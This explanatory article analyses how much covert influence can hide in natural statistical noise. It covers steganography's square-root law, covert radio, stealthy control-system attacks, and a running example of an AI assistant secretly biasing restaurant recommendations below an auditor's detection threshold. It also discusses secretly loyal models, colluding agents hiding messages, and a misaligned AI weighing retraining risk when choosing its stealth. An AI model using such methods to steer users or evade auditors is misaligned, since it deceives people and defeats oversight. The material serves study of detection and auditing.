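# How much covert influence can hide in natural noise: steering leverage against statistical detectability

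## What are leverage and detectability, and why might they pull against each other?

Covert steering means secretly changing a system to influence what happens in it. Most systems vary anyway. Prices move on days without news, the same drug helps one patient and not another, and a language model gives different answers to the same question. This variation helps hide interference, because a small change looks much like chance. But someone who interferes more strongly or more often gains more control and also leaves more statistical evidence. Researchers on steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking material), covert radio communication and the security of control systems have each studied this trade-off in their own terms.

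Suppose an AI assistant answers a million requests to choose between two restaurants that suit the user equally well, one from chain A and the other from chain B. An honest assistant would pick each with probability one half, independently of its other answers, but this one secretly favours A.

The *intervener* is whoever secretly changes a system to steer it. In the example, it could be an employee of the company that trained the assistant, a government that tampered with the training data, or the assistant itself, if training left it with a preference of its own. The *watcher*, usually called the warden in the technical literature, is whoever tests the available data for signs of intervention, such as an auditor who holds the log of all million answers. Each request is an *opportunity* for the intervener to act, and *n* is the number of opportunities. The *baseline* is the probability distribution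 of the data when nobody intervenes, which here is that of a million independent tosses of a fair coin.

A *nudge* is one small intervention, and its size is how much it shifts the expected value of what it acts on. If an A answer counts as 1 and a B answer as 0, then raising the chance of A from 50% to 60% is a nudge of 0.1. The intervener could raise the chance of A slightly on every answer, or it could pick one answer in five at random, set it to A, and leave the rest to chance. Both methods give A 60% of the time, and a watcher who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart.

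*Leverage* is how far the interventions change a chosen outcome, measured by either its average or the probability that it happens. A nudge of 0.1 at every opportunity adds 100,000 A answers on average. For an intervener who only wants A to win a majority, leverage is instead the increase in the probability of a majority. The choice of measure matters because once a majority is nearly certain, larger nudges keep adding to the average but add almost nothing to that probability.

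Even an honest assistant would rarely give exactly 500,000 A answers. The total would typically be off by about 500. This is its *natural standard deviation*, the typical size of an outcome's fluctuations when nobody intervenes.

### The watcher's test

The watcher has to decide whether the data came from the baseline or somebody intervened. A false alarm is an accusation when nobody intervened, and a missed detection is a failure to accuse when somebody did. The watcher can always avoid one kind of error by accepting the other. If it never accuses anyone, it raises no false alarms but misses every intervention, so its two error rates add up to 1. Deciding by coin toss also gives a sum of 1, so a useful test has to bring the sum below 1.

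*Detectability* is how well the best possible test can tell data with interventions from the baseline. The most direct measure of this is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The best test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to one minus this distance. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses it to analyse a radio sender hiding from a watcher. The paper assumes a strong watcher, who knows both the baseline and the distribution that the sender's signals would produce, and lacks only the secret that the sender shares with the receiver.

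Suppose the watcher sees one toss of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Heads is the event whose probability differs most between the two coins, at 0.6 against 0.5, so the total variation distance is 0.1. The watcher's best test is to call the coin biased if it lands heads. This test raises a false alarm 50% of the time when the coin is fair and misses the biased coin 40% of the time, so the two error rates sum to 0.9.

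The definition links leverage to detectability. If the watcher can observe the event that the intervener wants to make more likely, the watcher can treat that event as a sign of intervention. This test works better the more the intervener raises the event's probability. The link does not hold only when the outcome the intervener cares about depends on something outside the watcher's data.

Total variation distance is awkward for long series, since the value for ten tosses is not ten times the value for one. Researchers therefore mostly work with the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of intervention when there is one. In the coin example, heads is 1.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and tails is 0.8 times as probable. A watcher who keeps score in natural logarithms adds 0.182 for each head and subtracts 0.223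 for each tail. If the coin really is biased, the score rises on average by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.020 per toss.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The order of the two distributions generally matters, and Bash and colleagues put the baseline first, but for these coins both orders give about 0.020.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for any given false-alarm rate is to accuse when the total score passes a threshold. KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so it is 0.20 nats for ten tosses and 2.0 nats for a hundred. The table gives the values for the two coins, along with the false-alarm and miss rates of the test that minimises the sum of those rates.

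| Tosses | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 14% | 18% |

One toss gives the watcher almost no evidence. After a hundred, the watcher can accuse whenever it has seen at least 56 heads and be right most of the time. With a million, the KL divergence is about 20,000 nats. An auditor would find roughly 600,000 A answers where the baseline gives 500,000, give or take 500, and any sensible test would detect the difference.

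Two inequalities connect the measures. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For one toss this limit is 0.100, almost exactly the true value. For ten tosses it is 0.32, against a true value of 0.26. For a hundred it is just above 1, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, add the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which remains informative when the divergence is large. It guarantees that the watcher's error rates for a hundred tosses sum to at least 0.07, and the actual sum is 0.31. So a small KL divergence reliably means that the intervener is hard to detect, but a moderate one gives only a rough idea of the watcher's chances. Patil and colleagues also warn that KL divergence may be a poor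 measure of stealth over short periods.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Leverage over the average grows in proportion to the nudge, but the evidence grows faster. For a small nudge *δ* away from a fair coin, the KL divergence is close to 2*δ*² per toss. Cutting the nudge from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the number of extra A answers but quarters the divergence, from 0.020 to 0.005 nats. A small nudge therefore gives more leverage per unit of evidence than a large one. The square-root law of hidden communication rests on the same quadratic relation.

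Control engineers have made the trade-off explicit. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) calculates how much an intruder can degrade a system's performance while staying within a set limit on detectability. Patil and colleagues instead have the intruder maximize the expected cost imposed on the system minus *λ* times the KL divergence, where *λ* is how much of that cost the intruder would give up to leave one nat less evidence. A more cautious intruder has a higher *λ*. Patil and colleagues chose KL divergence partly for convenience, since the exact error rates of the best test are generally hard to compute for a given strategy.

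Researchers have applied the same reasoning to groups of AI agents that coordinate in secret. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), the detectability of this coordination depends on a divergence between innocent and coordinated behaviour, which the agents can reduce only by passing less hidden information. The paper adds that agents have far more places to hide information than a sender with a fixed medium, because they can change their messages, timing and actions as they go.

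### What "undetectable" can mean

In the strict sense, "undetectable" means that no test can succeed, however skilled the watcher and however much computing power they have. The mathematics of leverage against detectability uses this sense. In 1998, Christian Cachin gave the standard definition for hidden messages. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it, a scheme is perfectly secure if the KL divergence between innocent material and material containing a message is zero, and *ε*-secure if the divergence is less than *ε*. A hidden message can sometimes meet the perfect standard, but steering the frequency of the answers cannot, because identical distributions have identical averages. Our imaginary intervener therefore has to accept some detectability, and the realistic aim is to keep the best test barely better than guessing.

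Cryptographers often use "undetectable" in a weaker sense, to mean that no efficient test succeeds. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the secret key can tell the marked model from the original, even if it can query both repeatedly. Such watermarks exist. Strict undetectability is impossible for a watermark, intuitively because somebody with unlimited time could try every key. The weaker kind does little to protect an intervener who shifts an overall frequency, since counting answers takes very little computation.

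The survey also separates guarantees about one response from guarantees about many. Its example is an image watermark that makes a model produce nothing but excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass inspection, and the problem would appear only when someone looked at a collection of them.

Often, however, an influence is "undetected" only because nobody has looked for it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the running example. They asked language models to score 100 leisure activities by preference. Then, in a fresh conversation, they asked each model to pick at random between two of the activities for a group of friends, and repeated this for 10,000 pairs. Most models picked the activities they had given high scores more often than chance would explain, and mostly presented the picks as random. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation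 between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Access to a clock, which the model could have used as a source of randomness, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often chose its rule for reading the time after seeing the time. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14. Two Claude models at maximum reasoning effort showed no bias.

The models may not have been serving their own preferences, since the scores also tracked what the models thought was good for the user, and Betley and colleagues could not fully separate the two. The results also show no sign of a plan. But the bias was easy to find once somebody counted, and the tests in developers' published model reports had not captured failures of this kind.

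Individual users can't easily detect steering by counting outcomes, because each of them sees only a few. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which participants were asked afterwards whether they had noticed any promotional steering. When the system placed sponsored products without arguing for them, detection accuracy was 2.9% among people using a search page and 3.6% among people using a chatbot. We can infer little from these figures about what an auditor with all the records could find, because they measure what people notice unaided.

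### Why people ask this about AI

One reason is scale. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and people consult such systems about money, medical questions, legal matters and job searches. A slight bias in one widely used model could affect a great many decisions, and no single user would have much evidence of it.

Another reason is that somebody might introduce such a tilt on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders of AI projects, government officials or foreign adversaries could build AI systems with secret loyalties, and that such loyalties could operate at scale because an entire AI workforce might derive from a few compromised systems. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's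 interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users.

There is still little evidence of deliberate statistical steering. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, distinguishes loyalties that wait for a narrow trigger from loyalties that make a model look for chances to act on them in every interaction. The assistant in the running example is closer to the second kind. The summary's main example is of the first kind. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a principal under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. The summary says it is an open question whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods. It also mentions xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive queries.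 xAI said this was unintended.

How much detectability an intervener would tolerate depends on what it stands to lose. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions for a state caught tampering with an AI system, criminal prosecution for an insider, and retraining, modification or decommissioning for a misaligned AI. Different values of *λ* would represent these different stakes in the engineers' expression. An AI that expected to be retrained at the first suspicion might set *λ* very high.

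## Why does a hidden message grow only with the square root of its cover?

Researchers first worked out the mathematics of leverage against detectability for hidden messages. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter. They have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent, because an encrypted letter would make the warden suspicious. This is the prisoners' problem, and it is why researchers call the watcher a warden.

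Researchers in steganography call the innocent-looking material that hides a message the *cover*. Today it is usually a digital image. In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and a sender can replace the last binary digit of that number with one bit of the message. This changes the brightness by at most one step, which nobody can see. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, mentions a General Electric employee who hid 40 Excel and MATLAB files in a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself in July 2018.

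A statistical test may still detect a hidden message that people don't notice. Researchers usually assume that the watcher knows the hiding method and lacks only the secret key, which the receiver uses to locate the message.

An image with twice as many pixels cannot safely hold a message twice as long. The security researcher Ross Anderson reasoned in 1996, in a remark quoted in *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011), that a larger cover gives the warden a better estimate of its statistics, so the sender can safely alter only a smaller fraction of it. He thought this fraction might even tend to zero. It does, shrinking as one over the square root of the cover's size, so the number of safe changes grows only as the square root, a result known as the square-root law.

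### Deriving the law

Filler works through the simplest case, a cover of *n* independent bits that are each 1 with probability *p*. The sender uses the key to pick a fraction *b* of the bits at random and overwrites them with message bits, which are 1 with probability *q*. An encrypted message looks like fair coin tosses, so *q* is 0.5, and in this example *p* is 0.4.

Overwriting raises the chance that any given bit is 1 from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.1*b*. In the terms used earlier, this is a nudge of 0.1*b* on every bit. For small *b*, the KL divergence per bit is approximately

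*b*²(*q* − *p*)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.021*b*².

The formula has no linear term in *b* because the divergence varies smoothly and has its minimum at *b* = 0. It is zero when the sender changes nothing, and it can never be negative. Near that minimum, it grows in proportion to *b*². Because the bits are independent, the divergence for the whole cover is *n* times as large, or about 0.021*nb*².

Suppose the sender will accept a total of 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.1, so the watcher's two error rates add up to at least 0.9. To stay within 0.02 nats, *nb*² has to be below about 0.96, so *b* can be at most about 0.98/√*n*. The sender can therefore overwrite at most *n* times *b*, or about 0.98√*n*, bits.

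The table compares this sender with a careless one who always overwrites 1% of the cover.

| Cover (bits) | Natural standard deviation of the number of 1s | Bits the careful sender overwrites | Extra 1s, careful sender | Extra 1s, careless sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49 | 98 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 490 | 980 | 98 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 4,900 | 9,800 | 980 | 100,000 |

When the cover grows a hundredfold, the natural standard deviation grows only tenfold. The careful sender's additions also grow tenfold, so they always amount to about 0.2 standard deviations. The careless sender is equally safe in the first row, but adds 2 standard deviations in the second and 20 in the third.

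This shows that a sender can hide about √*n* changes. Filler also shows that a sender who makes many more will be caught. The watcher only has to count the 1s and accuse if the total is past the midpoint between the average totals for an untouched cover and an altered one. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, then bounds both error rates by a constant divided by *nb*². If *b* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, *nb*² grows without limit and both error rates go to zero. If *b* shrinks faster, the divergence goes to zero and even the best test does no better than guessing. At exactly 1/√*n*, the divergence approaches a constant that the sender can choose.

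The message can be longer than the number of changes, because the sender can also communicate through *which* bits it changes. A random message bit matches the bit it replaces half the time, so overwriting 980 bits flips only about 490. There are roughly 2⁶¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 490 positions out of a million, so in principle the same disturbance could carry about 6,100 bits instead of 980. Some codes come close to this limit, and the receiver can read them without knowing which bits the sender changed. With these codes, the message length grows as √*n* times the logarithm of *n*, while the number of changes still grows only as √*n*.

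### Covers with structure

Real covers are not strings of independent bits. The first general theorem avoided this problem by treating whole objects as the units. According to Vlasov, Andrew Ker conjectured the law in 2006 and proved it a year later for a sender who spreads one message over a batch of *N* covers. If the total message grows faster than √*N*, a watcher who pools the evidence from the whole batch eventually detects it almost perfectly. If it grows more slowly and the sender divides it equally, every pooled test becomes little better than guessing. (Priority is in dispute. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012), who prove a version for a watcher with a noisy copy of the message, say that the law was already in a paper of theirs from 2005.)

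Ker's theorem assumes that the covers are uniform and that both sides know how many there are. It can be applied to a single image by treating its blocks as a batch, but the theorem also assumes independent covers, and neighbouring blocks of a photograph aren't independent because they resemble each other.

Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) dealt with a simple form of dependence in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*. In a Markov chain, the probability of each element's value depends on the element before it. Their proof, which Filler sets out in full, makes three assumptions:

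- The hiding method treats each element separately: the chance of changing a pixel from one value to another depends on its present value, and not on its position or on earlier changes.
- The cover is a Markov chain whose statistics are the same throughout, and any value can follow any other with at least some fixed probability.
- The hiding method disturbs the cover's distribution at least slightly.

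The conclusion is the same when the cover is a Markov chain instead of independent bits. The watcher now counts how often a particular pair of values occurs side by side and compares this with the expected frequency. The dependence between elements of the chain decays exponentially with the distance between them. Elements far apart are therefore nearly independent, so the count still becomes more reliable as the cover grows.

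The third assumption excludes perfectly secure steganography, with which the message can grow in proportion to *n*. Filler, Ker and Fridrich doubt that anyone will achieve perfect security for photographs, because neither side knows their distribution exactly. For some methods, the assumption is almost certain to hold. The F5 algorithm, for example, hides bits by moving numbers in an image file one step towards zero, so it leaves a cover statistically unchanged only if all the numbers are already zero, and such a cover can't carry a message.

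The proof also assumes the watcher knows the cover's exact distribution, which no real watcher of photographs does. Filler argues that the law applies whenever the watcher can build any detector that does better than chance. But the first two assumptions still simplify real images a good deal, and the best modern methods deliberately violate the first by placing their changes where an image is already rough.

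### Tests on real images

*The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) distinguishes the law as a theorem from the law as a rule of thumb. The rule of thumb has held up well in experiments, including some where the theorem's assumptions clearly fail.

Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich ran the first tests in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), with three hiding methods and four detectors. The best-documented result is for JPEG images. A JPEG file divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 whole numbers, called coefficients, which give the strengths of different wave patterns. The hiding method was nsF5, an improved version of F5, which doesn't change coefficients of zero. Ker and his colleagues therefore measured a cover's size by counting its non-zero coefficients, excluding the one in each block that sets its average brightness.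 Counted this way, the covers had between roughly 16,000 and 250,000 coefficients.

The detector was a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning classifier. It learned to separate clean images from altered ones using 274 statistics of each image, such as how often each coefficient value occurs and how neighbouring coefficients are related. For each cover size, the experimenters searched for the largest message that kept the average of the detector's false-alarm and missed-detection rates at a chosen level. They plotted message size against cover size on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

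Filler reports fitted exponents of 0.532 at an error rate of 10% and 0.535 at 25%. The square-root law predicts 0.5, and growth in proportion to the cover would give 1. With an exponent of 0.532, a cover ten times as large holds a message about 3.4 times as long. The version of the law with a logarithm would give an exponent of about 0.59 over this range, so the plain square root fits these data better.

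By 2019 hiding and detection methods had both improved a great deal, and Vlasov repeated the JPEG test with newer ones. The hiding method, J-UNIWARD, estimates how conspicuous each change would be and concentrates changes in textured areas, such as a street, rather than smooth ones, such as the sky. The detector used 22,510 statistics per image instead of 274. Vlasov used two sets of photographs, 9,539 from a single camera and 10,000 from seven cameras. He cropped them to between eight and ten sizes and increased the message length with the number of pixels *N* according to four rules.

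In the first set all four rules gave the same message, 70,252 bits, for images of 2048 by 1536 pixels. For the largest images, with 7.1 million pixels, they gave

- 70,252 bits if the message stayed constant,
- about 105,000 bits if it grew as √*N*,
- about 111,000 bits if it grew as √*N* log *N*,
- about 158,000 bits if it grew in proportion to *N*.

Messages of constant size became harder to detect as the images grew, while messages proportional to image size became easier to detect. Under both square-root rules, the detector's accuracy stayed roughly constant, except in the smallest images of the first set. The second set of photographs showed the same pattern.

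Vlasov found that the rule with the logarithm kept accuracy slightly steadier, and concluded that it describes modern methods better. The evidence is weak because the two rules differ by only about 5% at the largest size, and Vlasov trained and tested the classifier only once for each combination of image size and message length. Cropping towards the centre may have changed the kind of scene as well as the size.

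Experiments of this sort can't test the law in its strict form, because nobody has the best possible detector for photographs. A better detector would shorten the longest safe message at every cover size. But the roughly square-root growth appeared with two very different generations of tools, so it is probably not the result of using one particular detector.

### Hiding a radio signal in noise

In covert radio, the sender either stays silent or transmits, hiding the signal in the noise that any receiver picks up instead of altering a cover. Bash and colleagues proved a square-root law for this case too. In their model, the sender can transmit one number at each of *n* opportunities, called channel uses. The intended receiver and the watcher each observe that number plus independent Gaussian noise. When the sender is silent, the watcher observes only noise with mean zero and variance *σ*²,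 which is the baseline.

Before transmitting, the sender and receiver agree on a secret codebook that assigns a random-looking sequence of *n* numbers to each message. To a watcher without the codebook, each transmitted number is a random draw with mean zero and variance *P*, which is the signal's power. Adding the signal to the noise leaves the mean at zero and raises the variance from *σ*² to *σ*² + *P*. The watcher therefore learns nothing from averaging the readings and can detect the signal only through the slight increase in power.

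For a weak signal the KL divergence is about *P*²/(4*σ*⁴) per channel use. This is quadratic again, but in the power. If the sender will accept a total divergence of *D*, the power can be at most about

*P* = 2*σ*²√(*D*/*n*),

so it has to fall as one over the square root of *n*. With *D* at 0.02 nats and a million channel uses, the signal can have 0.028% of the power of the noise. With a hundred million uses, it can have only 0.0028%.

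At such low power, the information the receiver gets from each use is proportional to *P*. This information therefore also falls as 1/√*n*, so the total over *n* uses is proportional to √*n*. The receiver can decode a signal so far below the noise because it has the codebook and can compare the whole series of readings with each sequence in it.

The other half of the theorem covers a sender who tries to exceed this limit. Bash and colleagues give the watcher only a simple power detector, which averages the squared readings. Over *n* readings of pure noise, this average fluctuates by about *σ*²√(2/*n*). If the signal's power shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, it eventually exceeds these fluctuations, and the watcher can detect it without knowing anything about the code. If the sender keeps the power low enough to avoid detection but makes the message grow faster than √*n*, there is too little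 power to keep all the possible messages distinct, so the receiver will make errors however long the shared secret is.

The secret key can be much longer than the message. In one of the paper's schemes, the sender and receiver share one random bit for every channel use, so a message of a few hundred bits could require a key of a million bits. Another of its schemes needs a shorter key, of order √*n* log *n* bits.

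A signal with mean zero can be much stronger than a constant one for the same detectability. If the sender adds the same small amount *a* to every reading, the mean shifts and the divergence is *a*²/(2*σ*²) per reading. With a million readings and a limit of 0.02 nats on the total divergence, *a* can be at most 0.0002 noise standard deviations. If the sender instead adds or subtracts *a* according to a secret random pattern, the divergence per reading is only *a*⁴/(4*σ*⁴), and *a* can be about 0.017 standard deviations, 84 times as large. The receiver can undo the pattern because they know it, while the watcher sees the additions and subtractions cancel. They also cancel in the total, so this method can send a message but does not push an average in either direction.

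### How much fits

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) calculated the exact constants in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*. For Gaussian noise and large *n*, the longest message that can stay within a divergence of *D* over *n* channel uses is √(*nD*) nats, or about 1.44√(*nD*) bits. With *D* at 0.02, a million channel uses can hide about 204 bits, or about 25 letters of text at eight bits each. A hundred million uses can hide about 2,040 bits.

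A sender who doesn't need to hide can keep the power fixed, so the message grows in proportion to *n*. With a signal as strong as the noise, the capacity is half a bit per use, which gives 500,000 bits in a million uses and 50 million in a hundred million. Engineers define a channel's capacity as the number of bits per use that it can sustain indefinitely. A covert message also grows without limit, but its bits per use fall toward zero, so a covert channel has zero capacity by this definition.

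The sender also cannot get around the law by sending many short messages. Wang and colleagues point out that using the same code repeatedly raises the probability of detection, because the watcher can combine the evidence. A sender who plans for two million uses from the start can hide about 289 bits in total, only 85 more than in one million uses.

The noise level does not appear in the Gaussian formula. Wang and colleagues assume that the watcher and the receiver observe the same signal. Louder noise lets the sender use more power but makes reception harder, and the two effects cancel.

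With other kinds of noise, the level does matter. In a binary symmetric channel, the sender transmits 0s and 1s, and noise flips each with the same probability. Suppose silence counts as a string of 0s. If flips are very rare, nearly every 1 the watcher sees is evidence of a sender, so the sender can use very few 1s. If the noise flips almost half the digits, the 1s are well hidden but the receiver learns hardly anything. The constant is largest when the noise flips 8.3% of the digits, where it is about 0.94, compared with 1 for Gaussian noise.

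Wang and colleagues show that, in channels with a finite set of signals, the square root law holds if no mixture of the other signals looks to the watcher exactly like silence. If some mixture does, the sender can imitate silence perfectly, and the message can grow in proportion to *n*. Some signals produce readings that silence never produces. A covert sender can't use those signals, because a single such reading would give the sender away.

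### A watcher who can explain part of the noise

Real watchers often know the cause of some of the variation they see. For instance, a radio channel may carry a public broadcast, and a watcher who knows the broadcast's format can estimate and subtract it. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, July 2026) extends the theorem to this case. The paper's watcher has all the side information it could physically obtain, including the protocol, the timing and calibration data. It subtracts its best estimate of the public signal and tests what remains.

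The message still grows as √*n*. Only the constant changes, and the longest message becomes

(variance remaining at the watcher / noise variance at the receiver) × √(*nD*) nats.

The remaining variance is the noise in the watcher's own equipment plus the error left by subtracting the public signal imperfectly. If the two are equal, the sender can hide twice as much as from a watcher who subtracts perfectly. If the remaining variance changes over time in a known way, the sender does best by making the hidden signal's power proportional to the square of that variance, so a moment with twice the variance gets four times the power. The proof shows that no code, even one that concentrates the signal in rare bursts, beats the formula.

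A watcher with side information can therefore shrink the hidden message, but can't stop it from growing with the square root of *n*. Halving the unexplained variance halves the message at every length. To leave the sender no noise to hide in, the watcher would have to explain all the variation, including the noise in its own receiver.

The result is theoretical, supported by numerical calculations rather than radio measurements, and it holds only under strict conditions. What remains after the subtraction must be Gaussian, with a variance the watcher knows. The intended receiver must also be able to remove the public signal, and the sender must not hide information in it. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases in which the watcher remains unsure of the variance, because the sender may then be able to hide a message that grows in proportion to *n*.

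## How far can hidden nudges move a total or an average?

A covert radio sender can let its additions and subtractions cancel, because it only needs the receiver to understand it. An intervener who wants to move a total has to push mostly in one direction, and the watcher can add up the pushes. Suppose there are *n* independent observations, each normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and the intervener shifts every one of them by *a*. The KL divergence of the whole series is

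*na*²/(2*s*²).

The total moves by *na*. Without an intervener it would fluctuate by about *s*√*n*, so the shift, measured in natural standard deviations, is

*d* = *a*√*n*/*s*.

In terms of *d*, the divergence is *d*²/2, so *d* determines both how far the nudges move the total and the watcher's chances of detecting them. The watcher's best test is to look at the total, since the individual observations contain no further evidence of a uniform shift.

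As with hidden messages, if an intervener keeps *d* fixed, the total shift can grow as √*n*, but each nudge must shrink as 1/√*n*. With enough opportunities, the intervener can add any number of units to the total, but they make up a shrinking share of it.

In the running example of a million restaurant requests, *s* is 0.5 and the natural standard deviation of the number of A answers is 500. If the assistant picks A 50.025% of the time, it adds 250 A answers on average, and *d* is 0.5. The table shows the results of larger and smaller nudges when the watcher accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and therefore accuses the assistant if it gives more than about 500,822 A answers.

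| Extra A answers | *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of detection | Total variation distance | Chance of an A majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 6% | 0.04 | 54% |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 13% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 0.38 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.68 | 98% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 4.5 | 91% | 0.87 | 99.9% |

These illustrative figures assume that honest answers are independent and equally likely to be A or B, that the watcher has the complete log, and that the watcher suspects a bias towards A rather than B. If common shocks moved many answers together, the total would fluctuate more and a larger bias could stay hidden.

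An extra 250 recommendations in a million would do little for the restaurant chain. They matter much more to an intervener who only wants A to win a majority, because they raise A's chance of winning one from 50% to 69%. They have this effect only because the contest is so even. If honest answers favoured A 49% of the time, A would fall about 10,000 answers short of a majority, or 20 natural standard deviations, and 250 extra answers would make no practical difference.

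A constant bias, like the careless sender's habit of overwriting 1% of every cover, eventually becomes visible however small it is.

### The fluctuation-response inequality

So far the intervener has shifted every observation equally. A cleverer plan might concentrate on certain occasions or react to events. Dechant and Sasa (2019), in *Fluctuation-response inequality out of equilibrium*, derived a limit that covers such plans too:

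change in average ≤ √(2 × KL divergence × natural variance).

The two physicists were studying how a physical system responds to a disturbance, but the proof uses only probability theory. Let *r* be the outcome, *V* its natural variance and *D* the KL divergence. For any positive number *h*, define *K*(*h*) as the logarithm of the baseline average of

exp(*h* × (*r* − its baseline average)).

The proof has three steps.

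1. Rewrite this baseline average as an average over data with interventions. To do so, weight each possible set of data by its baseline probability divided by its probability under intervention.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). This gives *K*(*h*) ≥ *h* × (change in average) − *D*.
3. Rearrange to get: change in average ≤ (*K*(*h*) + *D*)/*h*. If *r* is normally distributed in the baseline, *K*(*h*) is *h*²*V*/2, so the right-hand side is *hV*/2 + *D*/*h*. It is smallest when *h* = √(2*D*/*V*), where it equals √(2*DV*).

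The same argument limits a decrease. In the running example, *D* is 0.125 and *V* is 250,000, so the limit is √(2 × 0.125 × 250,000) = 250 extra A answers. The uniform nudge reaches this limit, so no other plan with the same divergence can add more on average.

The simple formula is a strict limit when the baseline outcome is normally distributed, however strong the intervention. For other distributions it is an approximation for weak interventions, and Dechant and Sasa give correction terms that depend on the baseline's skewness and higher-order features. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a strict version for every outcome whose tails are no fatter than those of some normal distribution, with the variance of that normal distribution replacing *V*. For fair coins the two variances are equal, so the limit of 250 is strict even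 though a count of answers is not exactly normal.

How weak an intervention must be for the weak-driving approximation to hold depends on the system. According to *A self-consistent criterion for the range of validity of weakly driven processes* (Nazé, 2026), the disturbance must be much smaller than one over the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the controlled parameter changes. For the million answers, that limit is 500 extra A answers, or one natural standard deviation. Near a critical point, where a system is on the verge of changing phase, the limit shrinks towards zero and the approximation fails.

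The simple formula is also inaccurate for rare outcomes. Suppose an event has a baseline probability of 0.1% and the intervener accepts a divergence of 0.02 nats. The formula gives a maximum increase of about 0.6 percentage points, but the exact calculation gives about 1.1 points, which raises the probability to roughly 1.2%. The formula underestimates the possible increase here because a rare event has a very lopsided distribution.

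Genthon and Lacoste (2020), in *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees*, give an alternative limit that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They studied growing colonies of cells, where natural selection is the disturbance. The change in the average equals the baseline covariance of the outcome and the likelihood ratio, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size can't exceed the product of their baseline standard deviations. This limit is exact for the rare event. For a normal outcome shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, the limit is 0.53, which is close, but for a shift of 3 it is 90, which is useless. Genthon and Lacoste compared the two limits numerically and found that which one is tighter depends on the distributions.

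The limit also applies to processes that unfold over time. Dechant and Sasa consider a particle in a fluid that is pushed around by random collisions. If somebody adds a weak steady force for a time *T*, the extra displacement is proportional to the force times *T*, but the divergence is proportional to the squared force times *T*. To keep the divergence fixed, the force has to fall as 1/√*T*, so the hidden displacement grows as √*T*, just like the particle's random wandering. Changing the strength of the random collisions instead would make the divergence infinite, and a watcher with a perfect continuous record would notice immediately.

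An intervener reaches the limit only if the outcome it steers is also the watcher's best evidence. *Exact finite-time fluctuation-response relations for Markov processes* (2026) gives the precise condition for weak disturbances of processes whose future depends only on their present state. The best running forecast of the outcome must change in proportion to the accumulating evidence of the disturbance. The number of A answers meets this condition. If the assistant also changed its wording whenever it favoured A, the change would give the watcher more evidence without producing more A answers.

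Experiments give the square-root relation some support. Language-model developers often optimise a model against a *reward*, a numerical score that stands in for what people want. Mroueh reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that this score improved roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, both when they trained the model and when they generated several answers and kept the best. Mroueh argues that the limit comes from the tails of the original model's scores, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

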